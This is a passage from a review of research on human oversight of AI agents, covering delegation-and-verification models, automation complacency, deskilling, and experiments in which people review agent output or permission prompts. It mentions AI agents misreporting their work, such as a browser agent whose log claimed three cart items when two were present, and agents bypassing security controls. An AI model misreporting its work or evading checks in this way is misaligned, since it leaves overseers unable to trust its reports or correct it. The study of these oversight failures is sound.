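Bonuses have mixed effects for a similar reason. Suppose the institution gives each worker 1 extra unit per success. A weak checker who needs 1.45 units of effort for manual work returns to it, and the institution's utility rises from 4.9 to 6.3 even after paying the bonus. A weak checker who needs 2 units keeps delegating without checking, so the institution pays the bonus without changing that worker's behavior. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding the checking itself shrinks the range in which delegation does harm. To do this, the institution must observe real scrutiny, which is much harder than recording that someone opened a file and clicked "approve".

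Huang and colleagues' one application to real data illustrates their model but barely tests it. It uses 38 X-ray cases read by one clinician, who got 45% of them fully right alone and 39% with AI. Recorded reading times were longer with the AI, so they subtracted an estimate of the time spent entering results. The fitted model then implies that this clinician should have worked without the AI.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

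The simplified version of Catalini and colleagues' model gives the costs of automating and verifying a task as

c_A(i) = i ÷ K

c_H(i) = w × t(i) ÷ S

The first line is the cost of automating task i, where i runs from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The second line is the cost of verifying the result, which rises with the wage w and with t(i), the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right, and falls with S, the checkers' experience.

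The verification time t(i) can range from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues define verification broadly. Reading a business strategy might take an hour, but they count the years during which the reviewer remains responsible for an undiscovered mistake.

It makes sense to automate a task when c_A is below the wage, and to verify the result when c_H is below the verification budget, the most anyone will pay for a check. The two thresholds divide tasks into four zones:

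| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. Suppose agents can cheaply do half of all tasks, people can afford to verify 60%, and the two are independent. Then 30% of tasks are in the safe zone (cheap to automate and affordable to verify) and 20% are in the runaway risk zone (cheap to automate but not affordable to verify). If K doubles, agents can cheaply do all tasks, and the runaway risk zone grows to 40% even though verifying has become no harder.

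The gap measures this risk poorly. In the example it starts at minus 10 percentage points, because it also counts tasks that people can verify but agents cannot yet do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the runaway zone drives the risk. But their equation for how AI systems drift from what people intended uses the gap, so it would show no drift in the example's first stage, when a fifth of all tasks are automated and unverified.

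Verification may also become more expensive over time. People gain the experience they need for checking from routine work, which agents take over first. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplified model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on practical work. If automation halves that time and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. Simulated practice could replace the lost work. Hiring more experienced people might not help, since their wages may rise faster than their checking speed.

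### Why a firm would deploy work it cannot afford to check

Some invented numbers show when a firm would automate a task in the runaway risk zone instead of leaving it to a person. An agent would save the firm $50 on a task, and a proper check would cost $80. There is a 1% chance of an error that does $20,000 of harm, which makes the expected harm $200. The firm would have to pay for a tenth of that. (Assume that a person doing the task would not make this error.)

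The firm loses $30 if it automates with a check and gains nothing if it leaves the task to a person. If it automates without a check, it saves $50 and bears $20 of the expected harm, for a gain of $30. It therefore automates without a check, and other people bear the remaining $180 of expected harm. The firm would leave the task to a person if it had to pay for more than a quarter of the harm. Cheaper delegation raises that threshold, to 30% if the saving grows to $60.

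Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms, but they only sketch this extension and leave its full treatment to a later version. In their main model, they assume that firms deploy agents wherever doing so costs less than the wage.

Buyers and readers can also refuse AI work. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can verify a piece of AI-written work, trust it or ignore it. Verifying is the best choice only when the work's chance of being right is in a middle range, since readers ignore work that is probably wrong and trust work that is almost certainly right. This range narrows as verifying takes more effort, until verifying is never the best choice. When checking is harder, people can therefore end up using less AI work as well as accepting more of it unchecked.

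The two kinds of misaligned incentive can add up. A firm may set a low standard because outsiders bear most of the harm, and its employees may then check less than even the firm would like.

### How well the assumptions hold

Catalini and colleagues treat human checking as scarce, and hiring more reviewers may not fix the shortage. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that hiring raises review capacity at best in proportion to the number of people, while the work needing review can compound. In Huang and colleagues' basic model, checking time isn't scarce, because the worker has one task and unlimited time. When they add a time limit, some people who would have worked by hand no longer have time to, and they delegate without checking. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a backlog, where each minute spent reviewing one output delays everything behind it, so fewer outputs are worth checking as reviewers get busier.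 Better tools could still add review capacity, as could automated checkers that don't share the agent's blind spots.

Workers rarely know the AI's error rate as exactly as Huang and colleagues' basic model requires. When the researchers let the worker overestimate the AI, harmful delegation becomes more widespread. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the time lost to this mistake in a similar model. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 10 hours, checking saves time overall whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Someone who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes per task but lose more than 33 once the extra errors take effect. To confirm that an AI is good enough to leave unchecked, someone would have to audit 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

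Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could look up the nine figures in a financial brief. The instructions set a price for each lookup and each missed error, so that a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When told the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either everything or nothing in 96% of cases, switching from nothing to everything as the rate rose from 2% to 5%. When told the rate was 3% though it was actually 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The sudden switch resembles the one in Huang and colleagues' model, but the reviewer was told what lookups and missed errors cost, which people have to guess.

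In practice, people also delegate repeatedly. This could improve or worsen oversight, since people may discover how often the AI fails or grow used to not checking. Huang and colleagues leave out learning and the loss of skill. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models a population that faces tasks repeatedly, and defines collective overreliance as people ceasing to verify the AI's output and simply accepting it. Catalini and colleagues include change over time, but mainly through experience rather than through what users learn about a particular agent.

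Delegators may be held liable more often than Catalini and colleagues assume in their worst case. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that American agency law can hold a principal liable for negligence in choosing or supervising an agent. Those rules were developed for human agents, and they deter little when harm is delayed, thinly spread or hard to trace. Where delegators are held liable, it can change their decision. In the example with a manual effort of 2, unchecked delegation is no longer worthwhile if liability raises the sum of the worker's benefit and loss from 14 to more than 20. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more when verifying took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious, as both models would predict.

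### Observations that would contradict the models

An experiment that changed only the price or effort of delegating would also test Huang and colleagues' model. If the model is right, more people will delegate, but those who already did will check each task as carefully as before. If they check less, the model leaves something out, most likely that delegated tasks compete for the same attention. It would also count against the model if good checkers gained no more from AI than poor ones, or if people who knew the error rate and bore the whole loss still skipped checks that were clearly worth making. A psychological explanation would fit that last result better. Gradual change across a workforce would not count against the model, since workers can switch at different times.

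Catalini and colleagues predict that unverified deployment will grow as automation gets cheaper, especially where firms pay for little of the harm. Evidence against this would be that the share of automated work that is effectively checked holds steady or rises, or that firms routinely leave tasks to people when the tasks are cheap to automate but cannot be verified, even if nobody would hold the firms liable. If unverified work were equally common under strict and weak liability, that would undermine their explanation, but not the claim that such work is growing.

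Any such test needs a measure of verification cost that does not depend on whether anyone verified. Otherwise, a researcher could place every unchecked task in the runaway risk zone after the fact, and no observation could contradict the theory. Researchers could time experts as they check a sample of outputs containing known errors, then see whether firms skip the checks that took longest relative to the harm the firms would have to pay for.

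## Laboratory research on automation complacency

In the formal models, a person who leaves work unchecked has decided that checking is not worth the effort. Psychologists who study automation have paid more attention to people who intend to monitor it but do so poorly. Most of their evidence comes from factories, aircraft and medicine, and much of it predates AI agents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

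Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can make its human operators more important and their job harder. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer is used precisely where it can decide faster and take more into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

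Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use. When experienced operators change the output of a plant, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and make it oscillate. After a long period of monitoring, an expert may handle the plant like a novice, and controlling a plant when something has gone wrong probably takes more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm may not have that long.

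The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors would not have that experience. Catalini and colleagues later raised the same worry, which they call the "missing junior loop". Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most training because they give operators so little practice. She drew on industrial experience and other people's studies and did not test these claims herself.

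### The flight-simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people monitor automation while doing other things. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

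Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted from its normal position, and the software usually detected the fault and reset the gauge. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the key for that gauge before the fault cleared by itself. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

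Some participants used software with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes for half of them and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, the software switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with changing reliability detected about 82% of the faults the software missed, while those with constant reliability detected about 33%. The software missed an average of 4.5 faults every ten minutes in both groups, so participants with changing reliability failed to detect about one of these, and those with constant reliability failed to detect about three.

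The two groups performed similarly for the first ten minutes but differed after that. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group. Within the constant-reliability group, people whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes were no more alert than people whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter because they thought people form an early impression of a machine and stop revising it if nothing changes. They were surprised that the level of reliability made no difference.

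In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Monitoring broke down only when it competed with other work. This may explain why, a few years earlier, an air-traffic-control simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration had not found the drop in detection that its researchers expected from computer assistance.

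A developer who watches a single agent is in roughly the position of people in the second experiment. One who runs five agents, or does her own work alongside one agent, is closer to the first. People also delegate so that they can focus on other tasks, as participants were instructed to do. The experiments therefore suggest that each extra agent makes her worse at noticing errors by the others, and that an agent with a steady record is especially easy to neglect. But the faults on the gauges lasted ten seconds, while a bad code change can still be found hours later. The result therefore applies best to watching agents work, particularly when they can do something irreversible, and less well to reviewing finished output.

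In 1996, Parasuraman and two other colleagues published an experiment testing a remedy much like Bainbridge's. Participants took over the gauges from the software for ten minutes in the middle of the flight. After the software resumed, they caught more of its failures than people who had never done the job themselves.

### Following wrong advice

Automation can also mislead people who are paying attention. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students flew another simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers gave all the students gauges that were always right, and told them so.

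Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The aid was usually right, so it may still have been useful overall, but students would have done better without it when it was wrong. In a follow-up study, students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of these errors.

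Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Both affect experts as well as novices. Ordinary practice does not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals.

Attention here includes taking in information as well as looking at it. People who follow wrong advice have sometimes looked at the information that contradicts it without taking it in.

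### Rare errors

As agents improve, reviewers encounter fewer errors, which makes the remaining ones harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this effect of rarity in 2005 with an artificial version of airport baggage screening, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They varied only the share of images that contained a tool. The last column of the table applies the volunteers' miss rates to 1,000 images.

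| Images containing a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they say that something is there. The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Wolfe and other colleagues later slipped test cases into the normal workload of radiologists who screen for breast cancer, where most images show no cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer.

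The table also shows that more reliable agents still reduce the number of missed errors, though by less than their error rates alone suggest. When targets become ten times rarer, from 10% to 1%, the number missed falls by a factor of about five. This improvement disappears if people delegate enough extra work. A team whose reviewers missed errors at the same rates as the volunteers would miss 16 errors in 1,000 tasks with the less reliable agent and 18 in 6,000 tasks with the more reliable one.

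One remedy is to plant errors so that they are less rare. Airports insert images of fake weapons into screeners' workload. Wolfe's group found that short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if engineers made it fail more often. Losing trust is less of a problem if reviewers know that some errors are tests and later learn which ones.

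### More automation and worse failures

Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Medical software, for example, might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug. Researchers say a system has a higher degree of automation when it does more of these things or does them with less human involvement. An AI agent that plans and completes a task is near the top of this scale.

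The best-known claim about degrees of automation is the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them wrote with another colleague. In the meta-analysis, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1), worse performance after the system failed (−0.34) and less awareness of the situation (−0.29).

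The harms seemed largest when systems went from only informing people to choosing actions. Among the six experiments that compared these two types of system, the correlation between type and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six measured such performance, so the figure only weakly supports a rule that people should keep making the decisions. Nine of the full set of 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the participants were students.

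Professionals may cope better with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear operators in a full plant simulator. As the degree of automation rose, the crews became more aware of the situation, and their performance during failures did not get worse. Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a valve, while the automated system kept working. They add that the study had only eight crews in each condition, that it did not measure routine performance, and that operators reported feeling more out of touch at higher levels of automation.

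The objection about the valve matters most for AI agents. The nuclear crews were like a developer whose agent helps her fix a broken program. Oversight is harder when the agent itself breaks the program and reports success. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis did not include professionals in realistic settings, and they consider it an open question whether its findings apply there.

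### When checking less is correct

Missing an error does not prove that someone was complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some events while looking elsewhere if they have several things to watch. A person should also check a system less often if it rarely fails, so a drop in monitoring may be a sensible response to reliability.

The gauge task illustrates his point. Suppose a participant could recognise a fault instantly but glanced at the gauges only once every 30 seconds. Because each fault lasted ten seconds, she would catch a third of them, about as many as the constant-reliability group did. If she glanced every 12 seconds, she would catch 83%, about as many as the other group. The detection rate isn't enough to judge whether 30 seconds is too long, because that depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much each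 glance worsens her performance on the other tasks.

Moray therefore wanted researchers to work out how often people should check a system, given its actual failure rate, and compare that with how often they do. Only people who check less often than they should are complacent. Those who check more often are too sceptical and waste effort, a possibility that studies of complacency usually ignore.

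The 1993 experiment fails this test because participants had no stated penalty for missing a fault or neglecting the fuel. Even so, two of its results are hard to explain as sensible sampling. People whose software changed in reliability caught more than twice as many faults without doing measurably worse at the other tasks, so the extra glances seem to have interfered little with those tasks. And a glance was worth about three and a half times as much to people whose software missed seven faults as to people whose software missed two, yet the first group didn't catch a larger share. That comparison involved only about six people per group, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

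Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey came closer to Moray's test in 2008. They gave 24 people a decision aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process, and recorded which information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally looked at less information than they needed to verify the diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, which suggests that experiencing real failures encourages checking more than ordinary practice does.

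But this experiment used a complete check as its standard, and Huang and colleagues' model shows that a complete check is not always worth making. In a full test, researchers would tell people how often the system fails, what they give up by checking and what they lose by missing an error, as Lijo did for an AI reviewer. If people still checked too little, the cause would be psychological. If they checked the right amount for their own interests but too little for everyone else's, an organisation would need to change their incentives, and training them to be vigilant would do little good.

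Likewise, the fact that developers no longer read every line an agent writes doesn't by itself show complacency. The evidence would be stronger if they didn't read more after moving the agent to a payment system, or after a new model started making more mistakes.

### Loss of skill

Complacency can develop within minutes and may disappear once someone pays attention again. Skill loss is slower, and paying more attention doesn't reverse it. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues also describes an experiment in which people alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes of manual control. Their manual performance did not suffer, so any decline presumably takes longer or requires less manual practice between periods of automation.

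The most widely discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen in real time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. The study covered 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI.

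According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that most of the doctors and several of the centres showed the decline, although each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

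The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the two periods or to examinations with and without AI, so patients who had an unassisted examination after the change may have been less likely to have adenomas. The centres were also busier in the second period, when they performed 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies on top of the 648 unassisted ones, so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI may have influenced the findings.

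A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it again. They counted the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
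|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI but showed no clear sign of having learned to find more without it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's adjusted estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, which is outside that range.

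The trial does not refute the Polish result, because it had few doctors, used a different measure and lacked random assignment. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The Polish doctors were working with and without AI in the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors who alternate come to expect the AI's marks on the screen, they may search less carefully when the marks are missing. That would be a problem of attention that could fade once they stop using AI, and the doctors might not have lost any skill.

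Neither study measured oversight directly. A doctor who finds fewer growths when working alone will probably also be worse at noticing the ones an AI misses, but researchers would need to test that using examinations where the AI is known to have missed something. An organisation that delegates to agents could run a similar test by giving staff a sample of agent work with known errors every few months and checking whether they find fewer over time.

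### From gauges to agents

The software in these experiments did one fixed task, and participants could learn in minutes what a fault looked like. An AI agent may fix a bug, write a report and book a flight on the same morning, so its success at one task is weak evidence about the next. A user who generalises from an agent's good record could therefore make a worse mistake than the participants who trusted the gauges. Variation in an agent's reliability might keep people alert, as it did in the simulator, but only if they notice it. Participants could see a gauge drift, whereas an error in a report may look exactly like the rest of the report.

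The researchers also set the participants' workload, giving them three tasks and deciding which one to automate. A person with AI agents chooses how many to run and can respond to overload by starting fewer, as Willison did at first, or by reading less of their output. An experiment with a fixed workload can't show which response is more common, or whether the choice changes when delegating gets cheaper.

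Driving is somewhat closer to delegating work to AI, because drivers can choose how to use the time that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, notes that adaptive cruise control still requires the driver to watch the road, while a highly automated car lets the driver do something else. Drivers who take up other tasks become less aware of their surroundings than people driving manually.

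Some people choose to delegate less than they could. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. The operators' skill was part of their status, and using it assured them that they could take over if necessary. Lower costs can have the opposite effect. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which revisits Bainbridge's argument through case studies, reports that cheaper cloud computing can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass their companies' procedures. Unlike the people in the flight simulator, these developers had a choice, and the procedures they bypassed were there to catch mistakes.

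## Controlled studies of people supervising AI systems

Since 2025, researchers have repeated some of this older automation research with people who supervise AI agents or decide whether to accept a chatbot's answers. The largest of these experiments tested whether people read permission prompts.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier would check each action in place of the user on most of the company's plans. To justify the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did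 no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

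Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had been as good at spotting the 116 commands the classifier allowed as they were at spotting the rest, they would have caught about 16 of them rather than six. People therefore tended to miss what the classifier missed, so they added little protection as a second check.

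The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of decline "approval fatigue". It resembles the drop in detection in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, but the evidence is weaker because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two percentages therefore describe different people, and Anthropic does not say that it assigned the timing at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers approved the command, since about five in six approved it even early in a session.

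A better explanation may be that the testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. In the model by Huang and colleagues, someone in that position has no reason to check. Developers working on a live system would probably catch more than 13.6%, though they might also face commands that are less obviously dangerous. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that people asked to approve every action can miss most dangerous commands, but 13.6% is not an estimate of how much real users catch.

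### Accepting a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people check more when they have something to gain. They gave people seven reasoning questions that each had an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

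Most participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the obvious but wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. The three main experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total. The table shows the share of questions participants answered correctly in two of the experiments. The last column covers only questions on which they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

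| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (359 people) | 46% | 71% | 32% | 80% |
| Third experiment, no bonus (212 people) | 42% | 69% | 31% | 80% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback (238 people) | 64% | 81% | 46% | 58% |

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many participants would have given the obvious but wrong answer without help. In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy from 46% to 32%.

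Relying on the chatbot helped people overall, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access to it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. If they had used it the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. More worryingly, it made them overconfident. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate.

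In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without a bonus or feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and feedback together, so either could be responsible. The feedback showed participants that the chatbot often made mistakes, which users of a real system may not find out for weeks. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with the bonus and feedback and 12 points in the group without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus and feedback improved accuracy overall, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from bad advice.

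In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy from 52% to 39% on questions where the chatbot was available. But people who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Most people may not have been checking the chatbot's answers even when they had plenty of time.

How people use an assistant may also affect their willingness to do the work themselves. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of participants with an AI assistant said they used it mainly to get direct answers, while 27% wanted hints or clarification. Those who had it solve tasks for them were later more likely to give up on tasks than people who used it to understand the problem or didn't use it. The groups had performed similarly beforehand, but participants chose how to use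 the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the result.

### Reviewing an agent's work

Reviewing what an agent has built is much harder than answering a short question. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and contained an error that those tests did not detect in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

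Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which there was a recorded outcome, or 39%. When they left an error in place, they usually felt sure of the result, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. The researchers traced what went wrong in each of those cases:

| What the participant did | Unfixed errors |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
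| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should return to zero. The main problem was that participants didn't know what to look for. Most did check something, so measuring how often they checked would have missed this.

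Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the error (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes), but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

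After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the next three, they fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better and understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the visible failure. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, users of a reliable agent would rarely see failures that prompt them to be careful, and that extra care would fade after a single correct task.

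The stakes were low here too, and one participant said the tasks didn't feel serious enough to deserve much effort. But people also miss many errors when finding them is their only job. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, and those in the first and last worked at a large technology company.

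In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Five of the 10 attempts to compile a list of recipes also went wrong, compared with one of the nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart. In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items, and the participant believed the log although the cart on the screen contained two.

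In the last study, participants had about five minutes to judge whether each of the agent's finished answers was correct, and they could use the web. Half of the answers were wrong. Everyone used two displays, but the order varied. One was much like the existing display and listed the agent's steps, while the new one also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display cut the average time they took to identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. But their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

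This may be partly because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent judged to be met, even when that judgment was wrong. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's approach seemed reasonable. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. It does show that reviewers can fail nearly half the time even when they know their task is to look for errors.

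The way a tool asks people to think about its output can make some difference to how often they miss errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts, with different exercises meant to make them think critically. Those whose exercise concerned assumptions missed errors least often, and those who considered "what if" questions missed them most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant.

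### Which failures people expect to miss

All of these experiments used errors of roughly equal importance, so they can't show whether people catch the serious ones. Mittal and colleagues studied this indirectly. They used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to build a list of 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, claiming to have done something it had not done, or continuing to run without making progress. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable they were.

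The more serious a kind of failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They considered bypassing a security control among the most serious and hardest to notice, and thought it much less serious for an agent to ask permission too often. If these expectations are accurate, people are least likely to catch the errors that do the most harm, and an average catch rate such as 39% understates the danger.

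But the survey measured what people expected, and nobody observed them supervising an agent. People may also rate a failure as serious because they imagine it going unnoticed. Respondents who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than other respondents did, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to cope, but the difference could also reflect who was in the survey. People can report only the failures they noticed, and those who gave up on agents after a bad failure would be unlikely to take part in a survey of frequent users.

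### Vague instructions and dishonesty

Easier delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die in private ten times and report the results. They paid 1 cent per point reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned an extra 4 cents.

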